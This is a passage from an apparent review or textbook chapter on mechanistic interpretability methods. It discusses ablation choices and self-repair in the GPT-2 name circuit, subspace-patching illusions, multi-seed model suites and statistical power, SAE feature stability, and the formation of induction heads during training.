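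Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict how to make the model fail. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra sentence about John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length does not explain the increase. This is good evidence that the model relies on repetition, but weaker evidence for the role of the particular heads, because, as the researchers concede, someone could have found such sentences without the circuit.

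### The score depends on the ablation

Miller and colleagues retested the circuit, varying one part of the procedure at a time. The original study had ablated whole heads, although it described the circuit as connections between heads. Ablating connections instead gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model did. Scores fell when the researchers used resample ablation instead of mean ablation, and when they ablated heads at every word instead of only at the words outside the circuit. Scores rose when they used more sentences to compute the averages for mean ablation, and when they calculated a percentage for each sentence and then averaged the percentages, instead of averaging the logit differences first.

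Scores also varied widely between sentences. They were higher when the repeated name came first, and a few sentences scored tens of thousands of percent. The average can therefore be near 100% even when the circuit scores far above or below that on many sentences.

To see whether one ablation method was right, Miller and colleagues used tiny transformers compiled from known programs. One of these models calculates the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. It has a connection that carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit, whereas resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection appears unnecessary. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had failed to recover the "correct" circuit when it was defined by zero ablation. All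 three recovered the circuit perfectly when Miller and colleagues defined it by resample ablation and had every method ablate connections.

Both answers are right for that connection, but they answer different questions. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the paper states the ablation method. For GPT-2, zero ablation would suit a researcher who wants to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, while mean ablation would suit one who only wants to know how it picks the name. This difference does not explain every discrepancy. The test closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed, which ablates connections at specific words, is the one that gave a median well over 100%.

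### When other parts compensate

Removing all three name mover heads from GPT-2 reduced the logit difference by only 5%. Other heads took over the copying, and Wang and colleagues named the eight most influential of them backup name movers. Researchers call this compensation self-repair, and it can hide a head's importance in removal experiments.

For example, in a hypothetical model with two heads, head A normally copies the correct name and adds 3 to the logit difference. Head B copies the name only if head A has not.

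| Heads removed | Added by A | Added by B | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| A | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If two attention heads can each compensate for the loss of the other, a researcher who removed them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Testing pairs would solve this problem, and GPT-2 small has only 10,296 pairs of heads. But compensation can involve larger groups, and the 26 heads of the name circuit alone have about 67 million subsets.

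Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how common self-repair is in ordinary text. They compared a head's direct contribution to the logit of the correct next token with the fall in that logit after resample ablation. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, other parts of the model have made up for the other 0.3. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, including Pythia-1B, which they tested on a million tokens from its training text. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

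Some of the repair happens because a transformer divides its running list of numbers by a measure of the list's overall size before producing its output. Removing a head usually reduces that size, so the division leaves the remaining contributions larger. By Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate, this made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. In other cases, certain neurons normally cancel part of a head's output, and they cancel less once the head is gone. Neither process requires a dedicated backup system. The GPT-2 backup heads are not only backups, since they sometimes copy names in ordinary text when no head has been removed.

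Rushing and Nanda think circuit searches can often work despite self-repair, because they only need to separate important heads from unimportant ones, and incomplete repair leaves some effect to detect. The risk of missing an important head is greater for borderline heads and for narrow tasks, where repair may be complete.

Brains can compensate in a similar way. *Methods matter*, a primer on interfering with animal brains, describes two regions that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Permanent damage to either region alone causes only a temporary deficit, but damage to both causes a lasting one.

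An intervention can also make a part look more important than it is. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, studied a brain region called Nif in zebra finches, songbirds that learn a fixed courtship song. When they silenced Nif with a drug in five birds, the song broke down into something like young birds' babbling. When they destroyed Nif permanently in five others, the birds started singing again two days later and produced nearly their old songs, without having practised in between.

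Nif sends signals to another region, HVC, which is thought to control the timing of the song. In other birds, the researchers destroyed Nif on one side while recording from HVC. Activity in HVC dropped at once and then recovered, and by the second day the song had returned to its earlier form. The learned song therefore does not depend on Nif in the long run. Silencing Nif had disrupted HVC by cutting off its usual input.

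Hu and colleagues compare this case with self-repair because the measured effect in both includes the reaction of the rest of the system. However, self-repair hides a head's contribution, while silencing Nif exaggerated its role. A trained network with fixed weights has no equivalent of the birds' two days of recovery, so ablating a head is more like the drug than the lesion. If later components depend on the usual level of a head's output, setting that output to zero could disrupt them even if the head carries no information about the task. Mean ablation reduces this risk, and Rushing and Nanda also recommend avoiding zero ablation.

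### Dormant pathways

Information in a network often lies along a direction that combines many neurons, so researchers also patch single directions. They measure the activation along a direction $v$ on two inputs, A and B, and change only that part of B's activation:

$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the measured values and $v$ has length 1. This is more precise than patching a whole component, but Makelov and colleagues showed that it can activate a pathway the network does not normally use.

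Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that outputs the number it receives. For an input $x$, the units have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $0 \times h_1 + 2 \times h_2 + 1 \times h_3$. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0, so only the third carries the input through to the output.

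We can also patch from input 5 into input 1 along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The first unit differs by 4 between the inputs, and the patch adds half of this difference to each unit. The hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch succeeds because it uses the first unit's variation to activate the second, not because this direction stores the number. Steering can mislead in the same way, since adding 2 to the second unit would also change the output from 1 to 5.

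Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2. They used optimisation to search one MLP layer for a direction that seemed to encode which of the two names came first. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average, but patching the entire layer increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot influence later layers, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. They also searched the residual stream just after that layer. Patching along the direction they found there reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average, and the reduction was still 127.5% after the same correction. The method can therefore find a direction that the model uses, and these checks help identify it.

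Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They show that even the third unit of the toy network, which plainly carries the signal, fails the correction test. Patching along it from 5 into 1 gives an output of 5, but only 1.8 once the part that cannot affect the output is removed. They also note that the suspicious patches in GPT-2 changed the preferred name in at most 4.2% of cases, and conclude that the search had found no relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues counter that several components contribute to the preference, so patching one of them can shift it substantially without reversing it.

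Wu and colleagues are right that the correction test can reject a sound explanation, but their toy example does not remove the conflict between the single-direction patch and the whole-layer patch. The layer may contain two opposing signals that normally cancel out, though Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely to hold so widely. Whether or not it does, the layer as a whole was not supplying the information that the single-direction patch appeared to reveal.

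### Many explanations for one network

Several explanations of the same network may pass every test with a perfect score. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network small enough for them to list its possible circuits. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran each circuit alone and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in these circuits as logic gates such as AND and OR, and found 45,543 consistent readings, an average of about 536 per circuit.

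They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that could carry it out. They accepted a match only if changing a step of the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network always gave the same output. They found 159 perfect matches for two candidate algorithms, with some for each. One algorithm might combine "A or B" with "not both", and another "A but not B" with "B but not A". Both compute XOR, and the interventions did not show which one the network was using.

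The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when Méloux and colleagues began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they began with algorithms. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. These are toy networks, and a large language model might be more constrained, but Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

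One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts and controls behaviour. Wu and colleagues judge explanations this way, by how often an intervention on the network has the effect the proposed algorithm predicts. The name circuit has had some success by this standard. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found that a larger GPT-2 model used about 78% of the same key heads for a different task, naming the colour of an object from a list. The model often failed at this task, and its circuit differed from the name circuit in a few places. Adjusting four heads to behave more as they do in the name circuit raised accuracy from 49.6% to 93.7%.

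For someone who wants to correct those errors, this may be all that matters. It is also a better test than faithfulness on the original sentences, because a change based on the circuit worked on a new task. The reply is less convincing for inputs unlike those used to test the explanation. XOR has only four possible inputs, so circuits that give the same outputs on all four are interchangeable for prediction. But two circuits that give the same outputs on fifteen sentence templates may give different outputs on other text.

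### Causal relevance and causal role

A successful mean ablation shows that replacing a head's output with its average over a set of reference sentences lowered the logit difference by a measured amount on the inputs tested. This establishes that the head is causally relevant. But the head might copy the name, influence where another head attends, or merely keep later activations in their normal range, and any of these could produce the same drop.

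To identify a component's causal role, Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation it is supposed to perform, then predicting where the effect should appear, which later quantities should change, and which should not. Wang and colleagues did this for the duplicate-token and induction heads, which might pass the S-inhibition heads either the repeated name itself or only the position of its first occurrence. Patching in outputs from sentences that altered the position signal reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Patching in outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position reduced it by less than 8% as much. The heads therefore pass on a position and not a name. Wang and colleagues left open how the induction heads produce that position signal.

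## Comparing many trained models

Researchers found the circuit for choosing the right name in a single copy of GPT-2 small. Experiments on that copy cannot show whether another training run would have produced the same heads, or whether models with stronger versions of those heads do the task better. To answer such questions, researchers measure the indicator and the target in many models and check whether the two vary together.

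For the grammar-following heads, each model $m$ has one pair of numbers, its attachment score $x_m$ and its accuracy $y_m$ on grammatical minimal pairs. The usual summary is the correlation coefficient $r$, which is 1 or −1 when the points lie on a sloping straight line and 0 when they show no linear trend. The sample size is the number of models, so testing each model on ten times as many sentences makes each point more precise but doesn't increase the sample size.

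### Populations that differ by seed, size or data

The cleanest comparisons use models that differ only by random seed, which usually changes both the starting weights and the order of the training text. Differences in training recipe then cannot explain a correlation between two properties of the models, but an event during training that affects both properties still can. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten runs at each of five model sizes and found two outliers in accuracy, both at the largest size. The loss jumped suddenly during those two runs and no others. Such a jump could weaken both a group of attention heads and the model's grammar, so the two would correlate even if neither affected the other.

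Size is a much stronger confounder. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) found that larger Pythia models have heads that attend more strongly to the immediately preceding word. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) found that larger Pythia models also distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words more like people do. These two properties would correlate across sizes, as would almost any two properties that grow with scale. Comparing models of the same size removes this confounder.

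Models can also differ in their training data. *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) examined 52 small models that make predictions from tables, each trained on a different dataset. Pairs of models that did better on unfamiliar tables had more similar attention patterns, with a rank correlation of 0.537. The 52 models form 1,326 pairs, but each model belongs to 51 of them, so the pairs provide much less evidence than 1,326 independent observations would. A structure that recurs across models from different companies is probably widespread. But those models differ in data, architecture and later training all at once, so a correlation across them is weak evidence about cause.

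### The available suites

Training many language models is expensive, so most population studies use a few public collections. For *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues trained BERT's base version 25 times, and each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips. *Pythia* (2023) introduced a suite of models for studying training and scale, with one run at each size. Van der Wal and colleagues later added nine runs at each of the five smallest sizes.

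| Suite | Runs | Parameters | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | 25 | One size, BERT-Base | Final model for every run, 28 more for five of them |
| Pythia | 10, one per size | 14 million to 12 billion | 154 per run |
| PolyPythias | 50, ten at each of five sizes | 14 to 410 million | 154 per run |
| GPT-2 replications | 10 over two sizes | 124 and 355 million | 600 per run |
| Llama 2 replications | 10 | 7 billion | 21, none of them public |

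The PolyPythias include the five original Pythia runs at those sizes. The seed also changes how documents are packed into training sequences, so models that differ only in seed are trained on the same text split at different points.

Models trained from different seeds can have similar scores but give different answers. The PolyPythias' accuracy on two science question sets was generally consistent across seeds. But van der Wal and colleagues also compared the models' individual answers, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and found agreement of only about 0.5 at the end of training. A study that tries to explain only the average benchmark score can therefore miss differences between models that a mechanism might account for.

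Sellam and colleagues also proposed a way to measure the uncertainty of results from such a suite. A researcher randomly draws 25 models from the suite of 25, with repeats allowed, draws test examples in the same way, and recalculates the result. Repeating this many times shows how much the result varies with the choice of seeds and the choice of examples. With only one model, the researcher can measure only the variation due to the choice of examples.

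### How many models a correlation needs

Suppose the true correlation between an indicator and a target across all possible seeds is $\rho$. To have an 80% chance of detecting it in a two-sided test at the 5% level, a researcher needs roughly

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{artanh}\rho}\right)^2 + 3$$

models. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The function artanh converts the correlation to a scale on which its sampling error is close to $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, whatever its size. For $\rho = 0.3$, artanh is about 0.31 and $n$ comes to 85.

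| Number of models | Smallest true correlation detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 10, as in the PolyPythias at one size | 0.79 |
| 25, as in the MultiBERTs | 0.53 |
| 85 | 0.30 |
| 270 | 0.17 |

With 25 models, a test would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about seven times in ten. Only an observed correlation of about 0.40 or more would be significant, so the studies that did detect the link would exaggerate it. A null result would also be imprecise. For example, an observed correlation of 0.1 across 25 models has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.31 to 0.48.

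Such a null is weaker still when seeds barely change the indicator. Suppose each extra point of attachment score really does raise grammatical accuracy by half a point, and everything else that varies between seeds moves accuracy by a standard deviation of 1 point. If siblings' attachment scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, the correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{0.5 \times 4}{\sqrt{(0.5 \times 4)^2 + 1^2}} \approx 0.89$$

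and ten models would probably reveal it. If the standard deviation is 0.4 points, the correlation falls to about 0.20 and the researcher needs about 200 models, although the heads matter exactly as much as before. In the extreme case, every sibling forms equally strong heads because the task demands them, and the correlation disappears for the very reason that the heads are essential. A null such as the one Chen and colleagues report across seeds for syntactic attention structure therefore needs to come with the spread of the indicator.

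Noisy measurement has a similar effect. If 60% of the observed variation in each measure is real and the rest is independent error, a true correlation of 0.5 appears as 0.3, and the required number of models rises from 29 to 85. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that much of the variation in gender bias they saw between seeds came from unreliable benchmarks.

Outliers can do the opposite and create a correlation. Suppose eight of ten siblings show no correlation between indicator and target, and the other two, whose training runs were unstable, fall four standard deviations below the mean of the eight on both measures. The correlation across all ten is then 0.76. In a population this small, a researcher should plot the points and repeat the calculation without any run that visibly went wrong.

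### The same algorithm in different heads

Some studies compare many models to test whether a mechanism recurs, which requires no correlation. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, searched for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints throughout training. They used four simple tasks, including the name task and subject-verb agreement. For each model, task and checkpoint, they used an automatic method to search for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

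The same step was often carried out by different heads at different points in training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head, which predicted the next item in a sequence, lost that function near the end of training, just as a head in a different layer became better at it.

To see whether the algorithm changed too, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the name task each step of the circuit accounted for, compared with all the components that could have influenced that step. They did this for models with 160 million parameters or more. Once the circuit had formed, the scores stayed steady for the rest of training, above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output and generally above 50% for the earlier steps. The larger models gave similar results, although the 160-million-parameter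 model lacked the duplicate-token heads that the others used.

One type of head has opposite effects in different model families. In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers lower the score of the correct name. The corresponding heads in Pythia lower the score of the wrong name, which helps with the task. The claim that language models have heads that suppress repeated names may therefore be true of both families, but the claim that these heads work against the right answer is true only of GPT-2.

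The study has only one run at each size, so it cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of the random seed. Larger models tended to have larger circuits, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task. But the suite has only six sizes in this range, and with six points a correlation must exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. Tigges and colleagues also caution that harder tasks, which small models cannot do, may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

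Rivière and Trott compared Pythia models trained from different random seeds. They gave the models phrases such as "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb" and looked for attention heads that attend from the ambiguous noun to the word that settles its meaning. In the main release of the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest such head was in layer 3 and put an average of 76% of its attention on that word. In nine other runs of the same model, the strongest head was in layer 3 about half the time and in layer 4 otherwise, even though all the runs developed the behaviour at a similar stage. Averaging the head's layer across runs would give about 3.5, which would not describe its location in any of them.

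The function of these heads is less certain than their position. In the original sentences, the word that settles the meaning always came immediately before the noun, so a head that attends to the previous word would also score well. When Rivière and Trott inserted words such as "kind of" between the two, the small model's heads were much less robust to this change than those of a model with 410 million parameters. Trott found previous-word heads in the same two layers across the small model's seeds. The layer 3 and layer 4 heads may therefore both just attend to the previous word, rather than work out meanings in two different ways.

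### Attention as a sign of the rule a model follows

Researchers can train many more models when the models are tiny. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 transformers to judge strings of parentheses. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. One accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the other also requires them to nest properly. The string "())(" passes the first rule but fails the second, because after three symbols the closing parentheses outnumber the opening ones. The training data included no such strings, so the researchers could not tell from a model's nearly perfect training accuracy which rule it had learned.

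The population covered 18 combinations of depth, number of heads and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), with 15 seeds for each. On 1,000 unfamiliar strings for which the two rules gave different answers, most models fell into clusters that followed one rule or the other. A few classified the strings by their first symbol alone.

Li and colleagues then found that, on familiar strings, some attention heads distinguished positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. Models with such heads usually applied the nesting rule to the unfamiliar strings. Depth could have confounded this result, since single-layer models never learned to nest, but the attention patterns still helped predict which rule a model applied after the researchers accounted for the models' settings. In a second population of 79 models, trained to turn English statements into questions,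 hierarchical attention was also linked to a hierarchical rule.

Ablation showed that some types of head that predicted the nesting rule suppressed it. In the question-forming models, ablating the predictive heads did not change behaviour on unfamiliar sentences. One possible explanation is that learning to represent nesting produces both the rule and these heads, even if the models do not use the heads to apply the rule. The correlation is useful for forecasting a model's behaviour, but it is poor evidence for the mechanistic claim that the heads produce that behaviour.

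Li and colleagues defend the forecast as a goal in its own right and compare it to genetics, where red hair is linked to painkiller tolerance. This seems right for deciding where a model can be trusted, but the forecast depends on new models resembling the population. Someone who wants to change the rule by editing these heads also needs the ablation result.

### Repeating the sparse autoencoder

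Seeds also matter for interpretability tools. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, kept a language model fixed and trained SAEs on it that differed only in their starting weights. An SAE uses one direction to detect a feature and another to write it back into the activation. Using each direction separately, they paired the features of two SAEs so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if both directions gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means identical directions).

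By this test, two SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30% of them. Two smaller SAEs trained on a Pythia model with 160 million parameters shared 42%. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the others. Some of these unshared features had convincing labels, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

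In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the other 95. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict the next word. The unstable features more often responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. These percentages can't be compared directly with Paulo and Belrose's because the models, SAE sizes and matching rules differ.

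Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions spanned by the unstable features of one SAE also described those of another SAE well, so the unstable features were not simply noise. Similarly, two people can draw different pairs of axes on the same flat surface. In a test with artificial data, 80 true features pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 reappeared almost every time, while the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that shared planes can cause instability, though not that they cause all of it in real models.

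Stability also distinguishes trained networks from random ones better than automatic label scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the labels could still score well, but the share of stable features fell sharply.

However, stability depends partly on the SAE's design and the amount of training data. An older SAE design had 81% stable features on the same GPT-2 layer, but it reconstructed the activations less well. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that closely matched those of the full-data SAE rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, while reconstruction was already close to the full-data SAE's. Even after 10 billion tokens, Gerasimov and colleagues found that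 about 8% of features were unstable.

### One model or a kind of model

Sellam and colleagues distinguish an artifact, meaning one particular set of weights, from the procedure that produced it. The claim "Neuron 221 in this BERT responds to questions about songs" is about an artifact. A model trained from another seed cannot refute it, because neuron 221 in that model is a different neuron with the same number. "Training BERT in this way produces a neuron for songs" is a claim about the procedure, so a single model trained that way without such a neuron shows that it is not always true.

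Confirming a claim about a training procedure takes more models than refuting it. If a researcher trains nine models with the same procedure and all nine have a structure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of runs that would lack it is still 28%. With 25 models out of 25, the limit is 11%.

A claim about a kind of model also has to state what counts as the same mechanism in different models. Trott lists five ways components may correspond: they may perform the same function, sit at the same depth, appear at the same stage of training, connect to similar components, or occupy the same region of weight space. Trott considers only the first strictly necessary. In Pythia, the evidence that some heads share a function is much stronger than the evidence that they share a position.

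Hu and colleagues recommend looking for the level of description that stays constant when the implementation changes, and cite work by Tigges and Gerasimov as examples. But a vague enough description will fit any model that can do the task. For example, "the model finds the right name somehow" only restates the behaviour, while "some heads copy the right name" is worth testing across models because a model could do the task another way.

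### When only one run exists

Each frontier model comes from a single, very expensive training run, so outside researchers have no other models trained the same way to compare it with. They can use several substitutes, each suited to a narrower claim.

A developer can train many small models with the same recipe. The work on Pythia gives some reason to expect simple circuits to carry over to larger models, but small models cannot help explain an ability they lack. The developer can also start from one pretrained model and repeat only the later training with different seeds. This suits claims about what the later training adds, such as a tendency to refuse certain requests, but every copy shares the chance effects of the same pretraining run. Released models from several companies can show that a structure is not unique to one company's models. They are not independent samples, however, because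 companies train on overlapping text and borrow each other's methods.

Training several SAEs on one frontier model checks whether a feature depends on the SAE's starting weights. Testing the model on thousands of prompts shows how widely the feature matters in it. Neither method adds a second model. Successive checkpoints from the same training run do not either, because they share a history.

Trott answers the complaint that most models have no closely related models to compare them with by pointing out that generality is no less important for being hard to study. But someone deciding whether to release a particular trained model needs only a well-tested claim about that model. Evidence from many models matters when the developer wants to apply the finding to the next model without repeating the tests.

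## Watching a mechanism form during training

Checkpoints from one run show the order in which a network's parts and abilities appeared, but they cannot replace separately trained models. A researcher measures the indicator and the target at each checkpoint and compares the two curves.

If grammatical ability appears before the grammar-following heads, that is strong evidence against the claim that the heads produce it. Finding that the heads formed first is much weaker evidence for the claim, because the same is true of every other structure that formed before the ability appeared. In the Quanta Magazine interview, Saphra made a narrower prediction, that a structure and the function it serves should arise together. BERT's grammar-following heads roughly fit this prediction, since they form just before the model's grammar improves sharply.

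Whether a mechanism seems to form before or after the ability it is meant to explain can depend on how the researcher measures onset. Suppose the right answer's logit starts 5 below the wrong answer's and gains 1 on it every 1,000 steps. Accuracy stays at zero until step 5,000 and then jumps to 100%, although the model has improved at a constant rate. A smooth measure of the mechanism would seem to rise first even if it tracked the same progress. Widely spaced checkpoints can also hide the order. If a developer saves the model every 1,000 steps, an ability that appears at step 1,100 and heads that form at step 1,900 both show up for the first time at step 2,000.

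### Comparing onsets across runs

With many runs, a researcher can ask whether the runs that form the structure early also acquire the ability early. This makes coincidence less likely as an explanation, but some runs may simply learn everything faster, as in this invented example:

| Run | Heads form (step) | Grammar improves (step) | Arithmetic improves (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1,100 | 3,000 |
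| B | 1,200 | 1,300 | 3,600 |
| C | 1,500 | 1,600 | 4,500 |

The onset of the heads correlates perfectly with the onset of grammar, but also with the onset of arithmetic. Comparing runs at the same loss, instead of at the same step, would remove some of this correlation. The onsets also have to differ by more than the gap between checkpoints to be reliably told apart. The Pythia suites have checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000 and then every 1,000 steps, so a structure that formed at step 600 in one run and step 950 in another would first appear at step 1,000 in both.

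### Induction heads

An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Dursley" followed "Mrs" earlier, the head makes "Dursley" more likely the next time "Mrs" appears. This takes two heads in different layers. The first head adds information to each word about the word before it, so "Dursley" is marked as having followed "Mrs". When the model reaches the second "Mrs", the induction head attends to the word with that mark, "Dursley", and copies it. An ordinary transformer therefore needs at least two layers to form induction heads.

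Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads produce most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text without any change to its weights. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token (a word or piece of a word) minus the loss on the 500th. To identify induction heads, they repeated random strings of tokens and looked for heads that attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time and raised its logit. They studied 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters, using one training run of each, and made six arguments for their proposal.

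1. **The heads and the ability appear together.** Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the in-context learning score rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4, and induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models developed neither. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, models became better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had previously come before "Dursley".

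2. **They shift together.** A head decides where to attend by comparing the current word with a list of numbers for each earlier word, called its key. Olsson and colleagues let each head mix a word's key $k_j$ with the previous word's, using $\sigma k_j + (1-\sigma)k_{j-1}$, where the model learns the proportion $\sigma$. This makes induction possible in a single layer. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than before.

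3. **Ablation removes the ability.** In small models made only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning disappeared when the researchers removed the induction heads. This was true from the start of the window to the end of training.

4. **The heads can do more than copy.** In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head that passed the random-string test also matched words across English, French and German. Another helped label pairs such as "blue pear" and "July bird" by category, with about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right category.

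5. **The mechanism explains the effect.** In small attention-only models, the researchers could work out from the weights how induction heads operate and why they should improve predictions later in a text.

6. **Large models resemble small ones.** The curves have similar shapes at every size, so the mechanism may be the same.

The table lists Olsson and colleagues' ratings of each argument's strength. The first rating is for the claim that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, and the second is for the claim that they produce most of it. A dash means no rating.

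| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appear together | Medium / medium | Medium / medium | Medium / medium |
| Shift together | Medium / medium | Medium / medium | Weak / weak |
| Ablation | Strong / strong | Strong / medium | – |
| More than copying | – | – | Plausibility / plausibility |
| Known mechanism | Strong / weak | Strong / – | Medium / – |
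| Resemblance | – | – | Analogy / analogy |

The case for large models therefore depends mainly on correlation in time. But the loss curve has a visible bump in the same window, and the models' predictions start to change in a different way. Any structure that forms in the window would match the ability's timing equally well. Olsson and colleagues themselves suggest a possible shared cause. Models may learn at this point to combine heads from different layers, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms at once. The altered keys do not rule this out, since they would help any mechanism that needs information about the previous word.

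The timing is also imprecise. The main series of larger models had 14 or 15 checkpoints, with the number of training steps doubling from each to the next, and at most one fell between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The data show that the heads and the ability appeared at about the same time, but not which came first.

### After the ability appears

Olsson and colleagues warned that the mechanism behind in-context learning could change later in training even if the score stayed constant. The ability can also fade. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences of eight labelled images, mostly of handwritten characters, followed by one more image to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could either find the answer in the sequence or remember it. To test which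 method a model used, the researchers assigned new labels at random, so that only the sequence could provide the answer.

Singh and colleagues trained models for up to 50 million steps, whereas an earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000. Accuracy on this test rose and then fell as the models gradually switched to answering from memory, while the training loss kept falling. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the switch. The researchers did not test large language models, and they suspect that the many rare words in natural text delay the effect. Still, a mechanism found early in training may no longer be in use at the end, even if the loss keeps falling.

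Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with another candidate, function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact summary of a task. Adding that summary to a model's activations can make the model do the task without useful examples. The experiments gave 12 models ten examples of a task and tested them on a new case. Heads that score highly as one type also tend to score fairly highly as the other, so Yin and Steinhardt ablated each type while sparing the top 2% of the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as much damage as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads did much more.

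In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Accuracy began to rise with the induction heads, so timing alone would suggest that they were responsible, the opposite of what the ablations suggest. Both results could be right, because the ablations describe finished models, long after accuracy first rose. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads contribute to the initial rise and function-vector heads to the later improvement. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction, so induction heads may help function-vector heads form. To test that, researchers would have to remove induction heads during training.

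The choice of target also explains much of the disagreement with the 2022 study, because researchers had used "in-context learning" for both the difference in loss between early and late tokens and accuracy on tasks learned from examples. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap was smaller in larger models. Function-vector heads mattered more for accuracy on tasks learned from examples.

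### Neurons that matter early

In image classifiers, a structure can fade while the ability it seemed to support keeps improving. Some neurons respond mainly to one class of image, such as cats. Researchers measure this with a selectivity index:

$$\text{SI} = \frac{\mu_{\text{max}} - \mu_{\text{other}}}{\mu_{\text{max}} + \mu_{\text{other}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{max}}$ is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{other}}$ is its average for the other classes. A neuron that averages 6 for cats and 2 for other images has an index of 4/8, or 0.5.

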